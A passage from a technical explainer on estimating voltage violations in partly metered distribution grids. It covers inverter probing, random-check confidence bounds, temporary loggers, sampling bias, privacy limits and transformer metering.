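These results are simulated, based on one year of smart-meter data. The correlation rule is a weak point because it treats a node as covered if its voltage moved with a metered node's voltage in the past. A new charger at the unmetered node could weaken that correlation without changing the sensors' readings much.

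### Making the grid respond

Grid probing uses inverters that customers already own. These electronic devices connect solar panels and batteries to the grid and can change their output almost instantly. Bhela, Kekatos and Veeramachaneni (2018), in *Smart Inverter Grid Probing for Learning Loads*, propose that the grid operator change the output of several inverters for about a second, record the voltages, and repeat this a few times. The operator then calculates which unmetered loads would explain all the recorded voltages. The changes in output supply the persistent excitation that a record of ordinary operation may lack.

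On the simplified four-house feeder, this would reveal nothing about the loads, because a given change in output shifts the voltages by the same amount whatever the neighbours are using. On a real feeder, the response depends slightly on the loads. If the voltage falls from 230 to 225 volts, a device that uses a constant 8 kilowatts draws 0.8 amperes more, and one that uses a constant 1 kilowatt draws 0.1 amperes more.

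The method has several conditions:

- The unmetered loads must stay constant during the probing, which lasts about 20 seconds.
- The operator must know the layout and the cable data.
- The inverters must act at the same moment.
- There must be enough probed points, close enough to the unmetered ones.

With ordinary voltage readings, the number of probed points must be at least 2 × O / T, where O is the number of unmetered points and T is the number of changes. For example, 21 unmetered points and six changes require at least seven probed points. The guarantee also requires every unmetered point to be next to a probed one. On the four-house feeder, probing from house 1 wouldn't meet this condition for houses 3 and 4. Each probed point can also serve at most T/2 neighbours. In one 34-node example, some probed points had to serve three neighbours, so six changes were enough but four were not.

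In the second part of their work, Bhela and colleagues tested how accurately they could estimate eight unmetered loads from four changes on a simulated feeder with real household data. They used instruments that also record the timing of the voltage wave. The errors ranged from about −30 to +40 percent, although the simulated meters were accurate to 0.01 percent and the unmetered loads varied by only 0.1 percent. The errors were larger without the timing data. The calculation took 95 to 180 seconds on a laptop, including the time needed to rule out changes that might push a voltage past its limit.

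Errors of that size are hardly better than those of a decent load forecast, and one kettle switched on at the wrong moment would increase them. Probing looks more promising as a test of the network model. Bhela and colleagues note that other methods use it to find the network's layout and cable data without knowing the loads. Suppose an inverter at house 4 supplies 2 kilowatts more and, according to the operator's records, the voltage drop there should shrink by 2 percentage points. If it shrinks by 2.4, the voltage drop per kilowatt in each cable segment is 0.3 percent instead of 0.25.

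### How many random checks are enough

None of these methods measures how often the model is wrong on feeders that nobody suspects. Random checks do. Suppose a share p of the unmetered feeders break the voltage limit. The chance that n randomly chosen feeders all turn out to be fine is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability of a clean result, (1 − p)^n, is below 5 percent, the operator who gets one can reject that value of p. Setting the probability equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The operator can then be 95 percent confident that the true share is no higher than this value of p.

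Take the earlier operator with 1,000 feeders, of which 200 have meters and four of those break the limit. Without any assumption about the other 800, the total could be anything from 4 to 804. Clean random checks narrow the range quickly:

| Random checks without a violation | Upper limit for unmetered feeders | Feeders over the limit in the whole grid |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 percent | 4 to 84 |
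| 60 | 5 percent | 4 to 44 |
| 100 | 3 percent | 4 to 28 |
| 300 | 1 percent | 4 to 12 |

Thirty checks give the same range as the earlier assumption that unmetered feeders are at most five times as likely to break the limit as metered ones, so the operator no longer has to defend that assumption. If one check finds a violation, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 percent for 300 checks.

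The formula works only if every unmetered feeder has the same chance of selection. Suppose 80 of the 800 feeders break the limit, all on streets where it's hard to park, and the technicians replace those streets with easier ones without reporting it. They could find no violations in 300 checks, and the operator would report that at most 1 percent of the feeders break the limit when 10 percent do. As Dell and Rambachan argue for validation samples in general, the result is credible because of how the sample was drawn, without any assumption about how the model makes its errors.

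If residents refuse access on 30 of the 300 feeders and the other 270 show no violations, the operator still has to account for the 30. Counting each refusal as a possible violation raises the upper limit on the violation rate to about 13 percent.

### Temporary meters and silent errors

An operator can make these checks with temporary voltage loggers. The operator should choose the feeder by lottery but can choose where on it to put the logger. On a feeder without solar panels, the far end has the lowest voltage, so one logger there is enough. With solar panels, the highest and lowest voltages can be elsewhere, and a worst-case calculation like Buason's can help find where to put the loggers.

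Thirty loggers that move every two weeks can cover 300 feeders in 20 weeks. But each feeder is measured for only two weeks, and one that exceeds its limit on five cold evenings in January will show no violation if it is measured in November. The 1 percent limit would apply to violations in a typical fortnight of the campaign, not over the whole winter. To learn about the coldest weeks, the operator needs more loggers at once or several winters. It should also randomise the order of the visits, so that it doesn't measure one district in autumn and another in midwinter.

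Where smart meters report only once a day, the operator may be able to get new measurements without sending anyone out. According to *Strategic Electric Distribution Network Sensing via Spectral Bandits* (2024), newer meters can report at high frequency on request, with a different group responding each time. The paper's method selects the groups to find voltage violations, but an operator could also draw them at random. Either approach measures only homes that already have such a meter.

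Sending the loggers only where the model predicts violations is a poor way to test the model, because it can't reveal the violations the model misses. Suppose the model flags 50 of the 800 unmetered feeders, and checks confirm 40 of them. The operator learns that most warnings are correct, but nothing about the 750 feeders without a warning. If 60 of those also break the limit, the model has missed more violations than it found. An unregistered car charger causes this kind of error, because the model's estimate and the usual warning signs all look normal.

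The operator can send some of its loggers to flagged feeders, to decide what needs fixing, and the rest to a random sample of the unflagged ones. If all 300 sampled feeders are clean, probably no more than 1 percent of the 750, or seven feeders, are silent errors.

### Cost, privacy and the value of a total

Sensor prices can change the best locations for sensors as well as the number used. *Sensor Placement for Outage Identifiability in Power Distribution Networks* (2019) placed sensors on a 30-node feeder to locate power cuts. When node sensors became more expensive relative to line sensors, the best plan used no node sensors.

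Privacy rules limit how operators can use household meters. Paruta and colleagues describe Swiss rules under which operators receive smart-meter data only once every 24 hours, so they have to forecast the loads in between. Zimmermann and colleagues cite one technical answer, a method by von der Heyden and colleagues that uses encrypted data to calculate power flows without exposing any household's consumption.

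A meter at the transformer avoids most of these difficulties. It requires no visit to a home, and the combined load of 100 households reveals little about any one of them. It can also be more useful than many household meters. In the German simulations, for example, it cut the median voltage error by more than a factor of ten.

Forecast errors often have the same sign at every house. Suppose 100 houses draw an average of 4 kilowatts each, with a typical variation of 2 kilowatts between houses, and the operator's profile leaves out the car chargers at all of them. The operator could ignore the profile and scale up the readings from 15 randomly placed household meters, but its estimate of the total would still have a typical error of about 48 kilowatts. Reducing that error to 10 kilowatts would take 80 household meters, whereas a single transformer meter measures the total directly.

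Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend metering transformers first, then adding smart meters where the risk of overload is highest. This order makes sense for preventing overloads, but it would make the metered feeders even less typical of the rest, so the operator would still need random checks to learn how its model performs elsewhere.

On the four-house feeder, the total measured at the transformer leaves the voltage at house 4 undetermined. A voltage logger at the end of the line would measure it directly. If the resident of house 4 refuses to have one installed, the operator may be able to put the logger in a nearby street cabinet and calculate the highest possible voltage drop over the last few metres of cable.
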